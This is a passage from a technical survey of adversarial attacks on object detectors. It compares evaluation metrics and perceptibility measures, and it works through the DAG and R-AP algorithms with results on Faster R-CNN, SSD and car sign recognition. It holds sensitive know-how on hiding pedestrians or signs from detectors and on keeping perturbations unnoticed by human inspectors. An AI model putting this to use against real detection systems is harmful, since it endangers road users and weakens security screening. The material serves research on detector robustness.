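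Papers on fabrication tend to report a false positive rate. *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on NMS, divides the false boxes by all the boxes the detector reports. This rate can rise even when an attack fabricates nothing. If a detector reports ten correct boxes and one false one, the rate is 9%, and an attack that hides the ten correct boxes raises it to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues instead divide false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives. A true negative would be a nonexistent object that the detector doesn't report, and there is no obvious way to count those.

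### Ten parked cars and one pedestrian

Researchers compute mAP more uniformly, but it doesn't measure how much an error matters. For example, a test set might contain 100 street scenes, each with ten parked cars and one pedestrian. A detector that finds all of them and reports nothing else has an average precision of 100% for both classes, so its mAP is also 100%.

In one scene, an attack hides a pedestrian who is stepping into the road. The detector finds 99 of the 100 pedestrians, so average precision for people falls to 99% and mAP falls to 99.5%.

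Another attack on the same image leaves all 11 correct boxes unchanged and adds 20 false cars on a building's wall. If the false boxes score higher than every real car in the test set, the ranked list for cars starts with 20 errors, and its precision rises to 1,000/1,020, or 98.0%, by the end. The usual calculation assigns each point on the precision-recall curve the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. Average precision for cars is therefore also 98.0%, and mAP is 99.0%, so this harmless attack lowers mAP about twice as much as the dangerous one.

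Success rates for the image with the hidden pedestrian also depend heavily on the metric. Chow and colleagues' vanishing rate is 1 in 11, or 9%, while PASR counts the whole image as a success. *Out-of-the-box* (2025), a study of black-box attacks, reports separate success rates for removing a detection, changing its label and adding a false detection. Readers can tell from these rates what kind of error an attack causes, but not whether it hid a parked car or a person in the road.

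### Separating location from class

Winter and colleagues keep mAP in their benchmark and add two measures, both with an IoU threshold of 0.5. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a well-placed box counts as correct whatever its label. The Classification Success Ratio, or CSR, is the share of all real objects for which the detector reports a well-placed box with the right class:

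CSR = (correctly placed and labelled objects) / (all real objects)

The table shows how much four attacks lowered each measure for YOLOv3, as a percentage of the measure's value on clean images. In these tests, Winter and colleagues computed EBAD and OSFD on YOLOv3 itself, and CAA on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together.

| Attack | Main aim | Fall in mAP | Fall in AP_loc | Fall in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
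| EBAD | Mislabelling | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| CAA | Mislabelling | 92.1% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OSFD | Untargeted error | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| Phantom Sponges | Fabrication and delay | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

CAA and OSFD lower mAP about equally, but YOLOv3 keeps nearly half of its ability to locate objects, measured by AP_loc, after CAA and very little after OSFD. EBAD lowers CSR much more than AP_loc, as expected of a mislabelling attack.

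Winter and colleagues describe CSR as "independent of localization failures", but localization failures do lower it, because their formula divides by all real objects, including those the detector never found. For a detector that was perfect before the attack, CSR falls to 50% if the attack makes it miss half the objects, and also if the attack makes it mislabel half but miss none. AP_loc distinguishes the two cases, falling to 50% in the first and staying at 100% in the second. A measure of classification alone would have to divide by only the objects that still have a well-placed box.

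This objection weakens the EBAD result but doesn't refute it. The attack lowered AP_loc from 79.6% to 64.1% and CSR from 85.8% to 42.0%. Average precision can't be higher than the share of objects found, so at least 64.1% of the objects still had a well-placed box after the attack. Only 42.0% passed the CSR test, so at least 22.1% had a well-placed box but a problem with its class. Before the attack, that group was at most 14.2% of the objects, the share that failed the CSR test for any reason. Vanished or misplaced objects may account for some of the fall in CSR, but mislabelling must have increased.

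Winter and colleagues describe CSR in two ways that don't quite match. They write that an object passes if its highest-scoring well-placed box has the right class, and also that CSR equals recall pooled over all classes. Suppose a pedestrian has a "dog" box with a score of 0.8 and a "person" box in the same place with a score of 0.6. The pedestrian fails the highest-score test but counts towards recall.

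AP_loc doesn't measure location alone either. After OSFD, YOLOv3's CSR was 25.6%, so at least a quarter of the objects still had a well-placed box, yet AP_loc was only 5.2%. A gap that wide implies that many false boxes ranked above the correct ones. Misplacement and vanishing both lower AP_loc and CSR, so the two measures together can't distinguish those failures. Neither measures delay.

Both measures also give common classes more weight than mAP does. If an attack hid the pedestrian in all 100 street scenes, mAP would fall to 50%, because people are one of two classes. AP_loc and CSR would fall only to 90.9%, because people are 100 of the 1,100 objects.

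## What counts as an imperceptible change to an image

Success rates and mAP measure the damage to a detector's output, but they mean little without a measure of how much the image changed, since an attacker who can repaint the whole image can defeat any detector. Researchers usually set a small perturbation budget and treat any change within it as imperceptible. However, the budget limits only how much pixel values change, and whether a person notices the change depends on much more than that.

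### Six measures of change

Take a patch of four grey pixels with values of 100, 120, 140 and 160, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One perturbation adds 5 to every pixel. Another adds 10 to the first pixel and leaves the rest alone. Four common measures compare them as follows:

| Measure | What it is | Add 5 to all four | Add 10 to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 4 | 1 |
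| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | √(4 × 5²) = 10 | √(10²) = 10 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 5 | 10 |
| PSNR | 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change) | 34.2 dB | 34.2 dB |

The first perturbation is larger under L0, the second is larger under L∞, and the two are equal under L2. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is higher for smaller changes. For images of the same size, it gives no information beyond L2, because it is computed from the mean squared change, which is L2 squared divided by the number of values in the image.

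The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images on brightness, contrast and pattern. Leaving out some small constants that keep the divisions stable, it is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)] × [σₓᵧ / (σₓσᵧ)]

where μ is a window's mean, σ its standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. Identical windows score 1. Adding 5 to all four pixels affects only the brightness term and gives 0.999. Adding 10 to one pixel also disturbs the contrast and the pattern, and gives 0.98.

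Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by feeding them to a network trained as a classifier, often AlexNet, and measuring the distance between the features the network computes for each. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference.

### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested these measures against human eyesight. Participants strengthened a perturbation step by step until the photograph first looked different. When 288 values scattered at random across a photograph of a cat were altered, the median change at which participants noticed was 62 per value. When the same number of altered values lay around the cat's eyes, the median was 37. At any given strength the two patterns have the same L0, L2 and L∞, so none of these norms can explain the difference.

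The size of the altered area also affects whether people notice a change. On the cat, participants noticed a block of 8 by 12 pixels at a change of 35, and one of 101 by 101 pixels at 12. An L∞ budget of 20 would therefore allow a change to the larger block that most people see. But a larger area isn't always easier to notice. On a photograph of a panda, participants noticed the 101-pixel block at a change of 6, and a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the block made it easier to notice.

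These thresholds are probably lower than they would be in practice, because participants could go back to the original photograph. Someone checking a camera feed usually has no original to compare it with.

Pixel norms can also greatly exaggerate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting an image produces a large norm, though people barely notice the change. For example, where a black region meets a white one, moving the image by one pixel changes values along the edge by 255.

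In Sen and colleagues' tests, SSIM and a distance between network features didn't match people's judgements either. The test of network features was harsh, though, because it used the last hidden layer of Inception V3, and some of the perturbations were designed to fool that same network by changing its features. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a better result for LPIPS, whose AlexNet version had a correlation of 0.94 with how readily people noticed adversarial changes.

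That makes LPIPS the best supported of the six measures for this purpose, but it relies on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes people can't see can shift such scores considerably.

### How visible recent attacks are

Winter and colleagues applied several of these measures to recent attacks on PASCAL VOC photographs. The table gives averages, ordered by LPIPS. The OSFD figures are for the version computed on YOLOv3.

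| Attack | ε | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |

L2 gives almost the same order of attacks as LPIPS, with only Phantom Sponges and the stronger CAA setting swapped. The order by L∞ is very different. For example, CAA at ε = 10 has a higher L∞ than EBAD at ε = 30, but only a third of its LPIPS. A typical VOC photograph has 500 by 375 pixels with three colour values each, or 562,500 values in total. Dividing L2 by the square root of that total, 750, gives a typical change per value of about 6 for CAA and 16 for EBAD. CAA's high L∞ must therefore come from a minority of values.

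Winter and colleagues' most striking example of L∞ being a poor guide to visibility is OSFD, but image resizing weakens the comparison. OSFD has the lowest L∞ of all, at 7, yet its LPIPS is 0.19 in their discussion (0.20 in their detailed results), against 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. OSFD resizes images, and Winter and colleagues measured L∞ before returning them to their original size but L2 and LPIPS afterwards. Changing every value in a typical VOC photograph by 7 would give an L2 of only 7 × 750 = 5,250, but they measured 8,256. Resizing must have added some of that change, and probably some of the LPIPS score. They mention no such resizing for CAA or EBAD, so those two attacks are better evidence.

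The values in the ε column aren't comparable across attacks, because the attacks don't all use ε in the same way. CAA, for example, limits each step to 10, but the accumulated perturbation has an average L∞ norm of 43.5. In Phantom Sponges, ε influences the L2 norm instead of L∞.

Winter and colleagues judged from looking at the attacked images that changes with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly visible and that those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. They call this "purely empirical" and note that finding a real threshold would take a separate study. Scores also vary widely between images attacked with the same setting. CAA at ε = 30 has a mean LPIPS of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Images one standard deviation either side of the mean would score 0.18 and 0.44, so the same setting can make hardly visible changes to one image and leave visible artefacts in another.

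*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, reports a similar spread. Its mean LPIPS is 0.09 for a budget of 8, 0.24 for 16 and 0.40 for 32. The paper avoids calling even the weakest of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low score on a distance measure doesn't prove that people can't see the change.

### Faint and obvious attacks in 2017

Two groups fooled Faster R-CNN in 2017 but seemed to disagree about how much the image had to change. Dense Adversary Generation used changes too faint to see. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) concluded in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that their attacks needed large perturbations, and suggested that a detector's box prediction acts as "a form of natural defense".

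Lu and colleagues' own experiments resolve most of the conflict. A tiny change was enough to hide a stop sign or a face in a single image. Finding one pattern that would hide the same object from many distances and angles was much harder. In the face test, a small shared perturbation hid the face in all 60 images used to compute it, but the detector still found the face in 16 of 20 test images. With a large perturbation, it found the face in only one of the 20.

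Printing made the task even harder. Lu and colleagues stuck three printed patterns to a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the first pattern in 121 of 185 images (65%), compared with 109 of 187 (58%) for an ordinary sign nearby. The ordinary sign was smaller, which may have made it harder to detect, but the pattern did little to hide the sign it was on. Only the most extreme pattern had a clear effect, lowering detection to 78 of 209 images (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the ordinary sign.

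The two groups needed different amounts of change because their attacks had to work under different conditions. Dense Adversary Generation had to work on one digital file, which reached the detector exactly as the attacker left it. The printed signs had to work from many viewpoints, after a printer and a camera had altered the pattern. Box prediction may have made the task harder, but the result can be explained without it. Lu and colleagues describe the same problem in an attack on an image classifier, where a picture of a cat that stayed misclassified at many sizes and angles had obvious artefacts.

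Resizing an image on a computer can defeat a faint perturbation. After Lu and colleagues shrank attacked images to half their resolution and enlarged them again, Faster R-CNN found the stop sign in all ten images with a faint, single-image perturbation, but in only 8 of 110 with the first multi-view pattern. AFOG, a recent attack on transformer-based detectors, has a similar weakness. With changes of up to 30, it cut DETR's mAP to 13.2%, but mAP was 66.6% when Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

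### Patches and printed objects

A visible patch changes only a small area, but the pixels there can usually take any value. L∞ and LPIPS are of little use for judging such an attack because it isn't meant to be invisible. Some designers try to make the patch look ordinary instead. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) hid people from Faster R-CNN with patterns for clothes and masks that resemble natural images. Their ε limits how much the pattern can differ from the natural image it imitates, so it doesn't measure how much the person's appearance changes.

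Physical attacks from 2025 and 2026 work under some conditions, but the tests are often narrow. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for a printed patch, 24 cm square, worn by a person. The tests used 20 trials per setting, with the camera 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and the person facing within 30 degrees of it. Many surveillance cameras, and nearly all car cameras, have to detect people from much farther away.

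Commercial cars have proved harder to fool than research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four recent car models. They reproduced three published attacks, computed each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop sign detection, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against other research models.

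Wang and colleagues think memory is one major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute if they had not yet passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. But memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the attacks fooled had it.

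### Who can alter a digital image

The faint perturbations that most of the benchmarks measure require control of the image file before the detector reads it. A person who uploads a photograph to a website that scans it automatically has that control, unlike someone standing beside a road. An employee with access to stored medical scans might also have it, as might an intruder in a network that carries surveillance video. Lu and colleagues wrote that their faint, single-image attack was "of no practical significance", which is fair for road signs but too strong for uploaded files.

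An attacker with access to the file has a reason to keep the change invisible only if someone else will look at the image. Sen and colleagues call this person the inspector. An uploader may want a banned object to pass an automatic check while the photograph still looks normal to viewers, and a doctor may read a scan that is also run through the detector. An intruder who controls a car's camera feed has little reason to make subtle changes if nobody watches the feed or reviews it later, and could make far larger changes or replace the images altogether.

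## Making thousands of candidate boxes misclassify at once

One way to attack a detector is to treat detection as many classifications of the same image. The second stage of Faster R-CNN labels each proposal separately, much as a classifier labels a whole photograph, so an attacker can try to make all those labels wrong at once. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) built an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) on this idea in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) reused part of DAG in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, where they describe DAG as the first attack on object detection.

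An attack on a segmentation network has one label to change per pixel, but a detector could in principle label every possible box. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, puts the number of possible boxes at the square of the number of pixels. Counting only boxes with edges on whole pixels gives about a quarter of that, or 8.8 billion for a 500 by 375 pixel photograph. DAG makes the problem manageable by attacking only boxes that the RPN proposes.

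### From one pixel to many boxes

Faster R-CNN takes the features for every proposal from one shared feature map. With the VGG-16 backbone, each position on the map depends on an area of the image 196 pixels across, and neighboring positions are 16 pixels apart. (The RPN's window is 228 pixels across because it uses a three-by-three block of positions.) Changing one pixel can therefore alter the features at about 12 × 12 = 144 positions. A proposal 128 pixels square covers only 8 × 8 = 64 positions, so a pixel near the middle of an object can affect every feature that the second stage uses for that proposal.

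Neighbouring proposals also share most of their features. A second proposal of the same size, 16 pixels to the right, shares seven of its eight feature columns with the first. The second stage uses the same weights for both boxes, so a perturbation that turns one from "dog" to "chair" tends to push the other toward "chair" too.

An attack can fail if it misses a single box. Suppose the perturbation turns nine of the ten proposals on a dog into "chair" boxes with scores of 0.9, but the tenth remains a "dog" box with a score of 0.6. If NMS runs separately for each class, it won't remove the dog box for overlapping with the chair boxes, and the detector still reports the dog.

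### The DAG algorithm

DAG works on a fixed list of boxes, the target set T = {t₁, …, t_N}. Xie and colleagues take the RPN's proposals for the original image and keep those that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. A proposal that qualifies for several objects takes the label of the one it overlaps most. The low limits probably help because a box with a score of 0.15 for "dog" falls below most confidence thresholds, but if it were left out of T, the perturbation could raise that score while relabelling the box's neighbours.

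DAG assigns each target tₙ, whose true label is lₙ, a wrong label l′ₙ. For each image, it randomly shuffles the list of classes so that no class keeps its own place, then takes the wrong labels from the shuffled list. All the dog proposals in an image might get the label "chair", for example. For PASCAL VOC, the list has 21 entries, the 20 object classes and background. An object therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being assigned background, in which case the attack tries to make the detector miss it.

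Let f(X, t, c) be the second stage's score for class c on box t in image X, before the scores become probabilities. The loss is

L = Σₙ [ f(X, tₙ, lₙ) − f(X, tₙ, l′ₙ) ]

and it falls as the wrong labels gain on the true ones. DAG lowers it by changing X. The boxes themselves stay fixed, so the gradient needs no term for the movement of a proposal's edges, which is the term that common Faster R-CNN code leaves out.

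A low total doesn't guarantee that every label is wrong, because one badly misclassified box could offset several that are still right. DAG avoids this by using only the active set Tₘ at each step m, meaning the targets whose highest score still belongs to the true label. Xie and colleagues also point out that this saves a lot of computation. DAG adds up the gradients of the active targets,

rₘ = Σ ∇ₓ [ f(Xₘ, tₙ, l′ₙ) − f(Xₘ, tₙ, lₙ) ], over all tₙ in Tₘ

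and scales the sum before adding it to the image:

Xₘ₊₁ = Xₘ + 0.5 · rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞

On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, each DAG step changes the value with the steepest gradient by 0.5 and every other value in proportion to its own gradient. PGD instead changes every value by the same amount. Because DAG rescales each step this way, its steps don't shrink as the active set does, and the largest change is still 0.5 when only a few boxes remain to be misclassified.

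DAG stops when the active set is empty or after 150 steps. It has no perturbation budget, so a single pixel value could change by up to 75 levels within the step limit, although most images need far fewer steps.

DAG stops when the active set is empty, which means only that every target has lost its true label. It would still stop if a dog it was steering towards "chair" ended up as a "sofa". This may explain why surveys disagree about whether DAG is a targeted attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls it targeted, while *Adversarial Examples* calls it non-targeted.

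### Two steps by hand

This example uses invented numbers and an image with only three pixel values. Proposals A and B overlap on a dog, and their wrong label is "chair". Proposal C covers a person, and its wrong label is "bus". A proposal's lead is the true label's score minus the wrong label's score. Each proposal has one slope per pixel value, which is how much the lead falls when that value rises by one level. The slopes stay constant here, but in a real network they would change at every step.

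| Proposal | Slopes | Lead at start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog → chair) | 5, 2, 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.375 |
| B (dog → chair) | 4, 2, 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| C (person → bus) | −1, 0, 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.625 |

In step 1, all three proposals are active, and their slopes add up to (8, 4, 4). DAG multiplies this sum by 0.5/8 so that the largest change is 0.5, which gives pixel changes of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. For A, "chair" gains 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 3.0, which turns the correct class's lead of 2.0 into a deficit of 1.0. B flips as well. C's lead falls by only 0.5, because raising the first pixel value pushes the dog boxes toward misclassification but makes the person box harder to misclassify.

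In step 2, only C is active. Its slopes, multiplied by 0.5/4, give changes of −0.125, 0 and 0.5, and its lead falls by 0.125 + 2.0 = 2.125. A and B recover slightly because they are inactive, but both remain wrong. The active set is now empty, so DAG stops with a total perturbation of (0.375, 0.25, 0.75). If A or B had regained its true label, it would have rejoined the active set for step 3.

### When the proposals change

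Running the detector on this altered image might not produce proposals A, B and C again, because the RPN also uses the altered features and may propose different boxes. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem, because their only target is the whole image. One-stage detectors largely avoid it too, since they score the same anchors in every image. Xie and colleagues found that if they attacked only the ordinary proposals in Faster R-CNN, the network could still classify some of the new ones correctly.

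Whether the detector classifies a new proposal correctly depends on how closely the proposal resembles the boxes in the target set. Suppose the RPN proposes a box D close to B, with slopes of 4, 1 and 0 and an original lead of 1.5. The perturbation lowers that lead by 4 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.75, so D is misclassified too, although DAG did not target it. A more distant box E, with slopes of 1, 2 and 0 and the same original lead, loses only 0.875 and is still correctly classified as "dog".

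Xie and colleagues therefore packed the target set more densely, so that any new proposal would probably lie close to an existing one. They raised the IoU limit of the RPN's own NMS step from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. If two boxes 128 pixels square are at the same height, NMS with a limit of 0.70 deletes the lower-scoring one when their centers are less than about 23 pixels apart. At 0.90, the distance is about 7 pixels.

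Ren and colleagues report that NMS at 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, of which Faster R-CNN normally passes on the best 300 at test time. To get 3,000, Xie and colleagues presumably had to lift that cap as well as change the NMS limit. DAG then discards proposals that fail the two tests for overlap and score, so the target set is smaller than 3,000.

The denser sets worked better. On a Faster R-CNN with a smaller backbone, ZF, mAP after the attack fell steadily as the NMS limit rose, although the attack also needed more steps. This fits the idea that errors spread between neighbouring boxes, but a direct test would compare the new proposals' error rate with their distance from the nearest target.

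Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) handled changing proposals differently in *ShapeShifter*, an attack that uses printed stop signs. Their method reruns the RPN at every step to update the boxes as the image changes, treats those boxes as fixed for that step, and lowers their average classification loss for a chosen wrong label. They call this an approximation because each gradient still ignores how the boxes will move. Even so, in indoor photographs from various distances and angles, Faster R-CNN identified one of the signs as a person 87% of the time. Chow and colleagues also write DAG's formula with proposals from the current image instead of the original one, so their results may come from a slightly different algorithm.

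### Results on PASCAL VOC

Xie and colleagues attacked four Faster R-CNN models on all 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. Each model had one of two backbones and was trained on either VOC 2007 alone or VOC 2007 and 2012 together. As a control, the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image.

| Backbone and training images | Clean mAP | After DAG | After shuffled DAG |
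|---|---|---|---|
| ZF, 2007 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZF, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

Shuffling rearranges the perturbation's values without changing them, so its L0, L2 and L∞ norms stay the same, but the damage almost disappears. The detectors therefore fail because of the perturbation's pattern, not just the strength of the noise.

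In both pairs of models, the one trained on more images had a higher mAP before the attack and a lower one after it. Xie and colleagues suggest that more training data often makes a network more sensitive to the perturbation, but two pairs are weak evidence for that.

The attack took an average of 47 steps on the ZF model trained on 2007 images and 41 on its VGG-16 counterpart. Fewer than 1% of images reached the 150-step limit with some targets still classified correctly. Xie and colleagues also ran DAG on segmentation networks and concluded that detectors are generally harder to attack, arguably because they have many more potential targets. Their step counts only partly support this. The segmentation network based on AlexNet, an older and smaller backbone, needed 32 steps, but the one based on VGG-16 needed 54, more than either detector. The explanation is also doubtful, because DAG never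 attacks most of the potential boxes. It attacks at most a few thousand targets in a detector, but up to 187,500 in a segmentation network when the photograph is 500 by 375 pixels.

The perturbations are very faint on average. Xie and colleagues measure perceptibility as the root mean square change per pixel, combining the three colours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the four detectors range from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 2.7 × 10⁻³, or 0.2 to 0.4 of a level for a typical colour value in an ordinary 8-bit image. Because 8-bit files store only whole levels, saving the attacked image in one would round many of these changes to zero. The larger changes, which stay below 10 levels in one photograph they show, would mostly survive.

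Some perturbations can be visible even when the average is small. Wei and colleagues show four photographs on which DAG took 1, 81, 133 and 41 steps. The perturbation was imperceptible in the first, of a cat, but they describe it as "very obvious" in the second, of a motorbike. Without a perturbation budget, DAG keeps adding to the perturbation as long as any target is still classified correctly, so the images that take the most steps tend to be the most visibly altered.

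### Whether detection is only repeated classification

DAG's loss has no term for box position or size. In Chow and colleagues' tests, DAG still cut the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 3.56%. Untargeted TOG, which attacks objectness, position and class together, cut it to 2.64%.

Attacking box positions alone works nearly as well as attacking class scores. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, used PGD to attack an SSD detector on PASCAL VOC. Raising only the classification loss reduced mAP from 78.7% to 1.8%, and raising only the position loss reduced it to 2.6%. A detection needs both the right class and a well-placed box to count towards mAP, so ruining either is enough. Both outputs also depend on the same backbone features, so a perturbation computed for one can easily disturb the other.

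The box locations that DAG leaves intact may matter more in practice than the mAP figures suggest. If DAG turns a pedestrian into a "chair" in the right place, mAP counts a missed person, but a car that brakes for any obstacle might still stop. Xie and colleagues report only mAP for detection, which can't distinguish a mislabeled box from one that disappears. Winter and colleagues' AP_loc would come closer to distinguishing them.

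Treating detection as repeated classification doesn't specify which boxes to classify. DAG needs a list of candidates with class scores, and an RPN is one way to get it. A one-stage detector's candidates have class scores too, and can presumably serve as the target set. Chow and colleagues wrote in 2020 that DAG "cannot be applied or extended" to one-stage detectors because these have no proposals, but Lébé and colleagues have since run it on SSD and on the anchor-free FCOS.

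DAG's biggest gap is its handling of background. For simplicity, Xie and colleagues leave targets whose true label is background unchanged, and the two tests for proposals already exclude nearly all such boxes. Since most candidates in an image are background, DAG ignores most of the detector's decisions. It cannot deliberately create an object in an empty area, and its loss does not prevent one from appearing there by accident. A candidate that failed the tests can also produce a correct box, as happened when Liao and colleagues attacked only the points that CenterNet had reported.

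### How DAG compares with later attacks

Chow and colleagues tested four untargeted attacks on the same Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues designed RAP to attack the region proposal network, and note that it could be combined with DAG, which targets a different stage. Wei and colleagues' attack, UEA, trains a separate network to produce perturbations.

| Attack | mAP after attack | L∞ (scale 0 to 1) | SSIM | Seconds per image |
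|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64% | 0.031 | 0.862 | 1.68 |
| DAG | 3.56% | 0.024 | 0.999 | 7.99 |
| RAP | 4.78% | 0.082 | 0.994 | 4.04 |
| UEA | 18.07% | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.17 |

DAG did almost as much damage as TOG with a much fainter perturbation, but took longer. It altered about half of the pixels, while TOG altered almost all of them. Chow and colleagues attribute the low distortion of DAG and RAP to their use of more steps, over 30 compared with TOG's ten. DAG's proportional steps probably contribute too, since they leave pixels with little influence on the scores almost unchanged.

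The faint pattern is also fragile when images are resized. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations for 600-by-600-pixel images, then resized the results. At 500 by 500, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 46.58% after DAG but only 15.07% after TOG, compared with 68.00% for clean images.

UEA did poorly in the table, but Chow and colleagues had to enlarge its 300 by 300 pixel images for a detector that takes 600 by 600 inputs, which they think weakened the attack. Wei and colleagues trained UEA's network with DAG's class loss, plus a second loss on the backbone's features to help the perturbations transfer to other detectors. In their own tests, DAG and UEA each cut a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 70% to 5%, but UEA took 0.01 seconds per image and DAG took 9.3. Most of DAG's running time goes to solving the problem again for every image, which a trained network avoids.

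In tests by Lébé and colleagues, DAG was the strongest of six attacks on the ordinary SSD, cutting mAP from 78.7% to 0.0%, while the others left between 1.2% and 2.6%. Some of its advantage may come from running for 100 steps, against 40 for PGD and 50 for TOG. The L2 budget of 3.0 also allowed a typical change of about 1.5 levels per colour value, several times what Xie and colleagues measured. On LipSSD, a version of SSD designed to limit how much a small change in the image can alter the output, PGD on the classification loss was stronger than DAG, leaving an mAP of 16.6% against 25.7%.

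DAG looks much weaker as a baseline for transformer-based detectors, partly because researchers compute it on a different model from the one they attack. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) lists DETR's mAP as 42.1% on clean images, 28.6% after DAG computed on a surrogate, and 0.97% after the paper's own attack, computed on DETR itself.

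## Attacking region proposals, objectness and box position

DAG attacks class labels, the only output that a detector shares with a classifier. An attacker can instead corrupt the objectness scores to make the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there, or corrupt the box offsets to misplace the boxes.

### R-AP: attacking the region proposal network

Li and colleagues designed Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP, or RAP in some papers) to attack only the region proposal network (RPN), because an object the RPN misses never reaches the detector's second stage.

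R-AP counts a proposal as positive if its IoU with any real object is above 0.1 and its objectness score is above 0.4. It ignores all other proposals, because the second stage depends mainly on the positive ones. The loss has two parts, both summed over the positive proposals. The label loss is

L_label = Σ log(s)

where s is a proposal's objectness score, so lowering the loss lowers the scores. The shape loss is

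L_shape = Σ [ (tₓ − τ)² + (t_y − τ)² + (t_w − τ)² + (t_h − τ)² ]

where the t values are the proposal's four offsets and τ is 100,000. Ordinary offsets are rarely far from zero, and no perturbation will bring one anywhere near 100,000. In practice the huge target only sets a direction, which is to raise all four offsets. A modest rise is enough to do damage. If an anchor 128 pixels square already fits an object, its offsets should all be 0. With offsets of 0.5, the proposal moves 64 pixels right and 64 down and grows to 211 pixels square, and its IoU with the object falls to 0.22. The second stage adjusts the box again and may correct part of the error, but it has to work with features from the wrong area.

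Because τ is so large, the slope of the shape loss with respect to each offset is about −200,000, whereas the slope of the label loss with respect to a proposal's raw score, before the sigmoid, never exceeds 1. R-AP adds the two losses without weighting them, so the shape loss determines nearly the whole perturbation unless the code scales them differently from the published formula. Objectness scores would then fall mostly because they depend on the same features as the box offsets. Li and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

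Each step changes the image by an L2 distance of 30, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The attack stops when no positive proposals remain, when the PSNR of the image's brightness falls below 30 dB, or after 210 steps. Li and colleagues chose 30 dB because lossy image compression typically gives values between 30 and 50 dB. This threshold corresponds to a typical brightness change of about 8 levels, but it doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. In their experiments, the attack ran for all 210 steps on every image, and the PSNR stayed above 30 dB. The step limit almost guarantees that the PSNR stays above the threshold, because on a 640 by 480 image, even 210 steps in the same direction would change a typical colour value by only 6.6 levels.

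Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 random COCO images. They attacked Faster R-CNN with five backbones and computed each perturbation on the detector's own RPN.

| Backbone | Clean mAP, IoU 0.5 | After R-AP | Clean mAP, IoU 0.7 | After R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.2% | 5.1% | 47.3% | 3.1% |
| MobileNet | 47.1% | 11.0% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 6.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5% | 16.8% | 53.6% | 11.0% |
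| ResNet-152 | 64.8% | 17.3% | 54.5% | 10.6% |

Random noise lowered mAP by less than one percentage point. With all five backbones, the attack removed a larger share of mAP at the stricter IoU threshold. With VGG-16, for example, it left 8.6% of the clean mAP at a threshold of 0.5 and 6.6% at 0.7. Misplaced boxes would produce this pattern, but other kinds of damage might too, since a stricter threshold generally counts fewer detections as correct.

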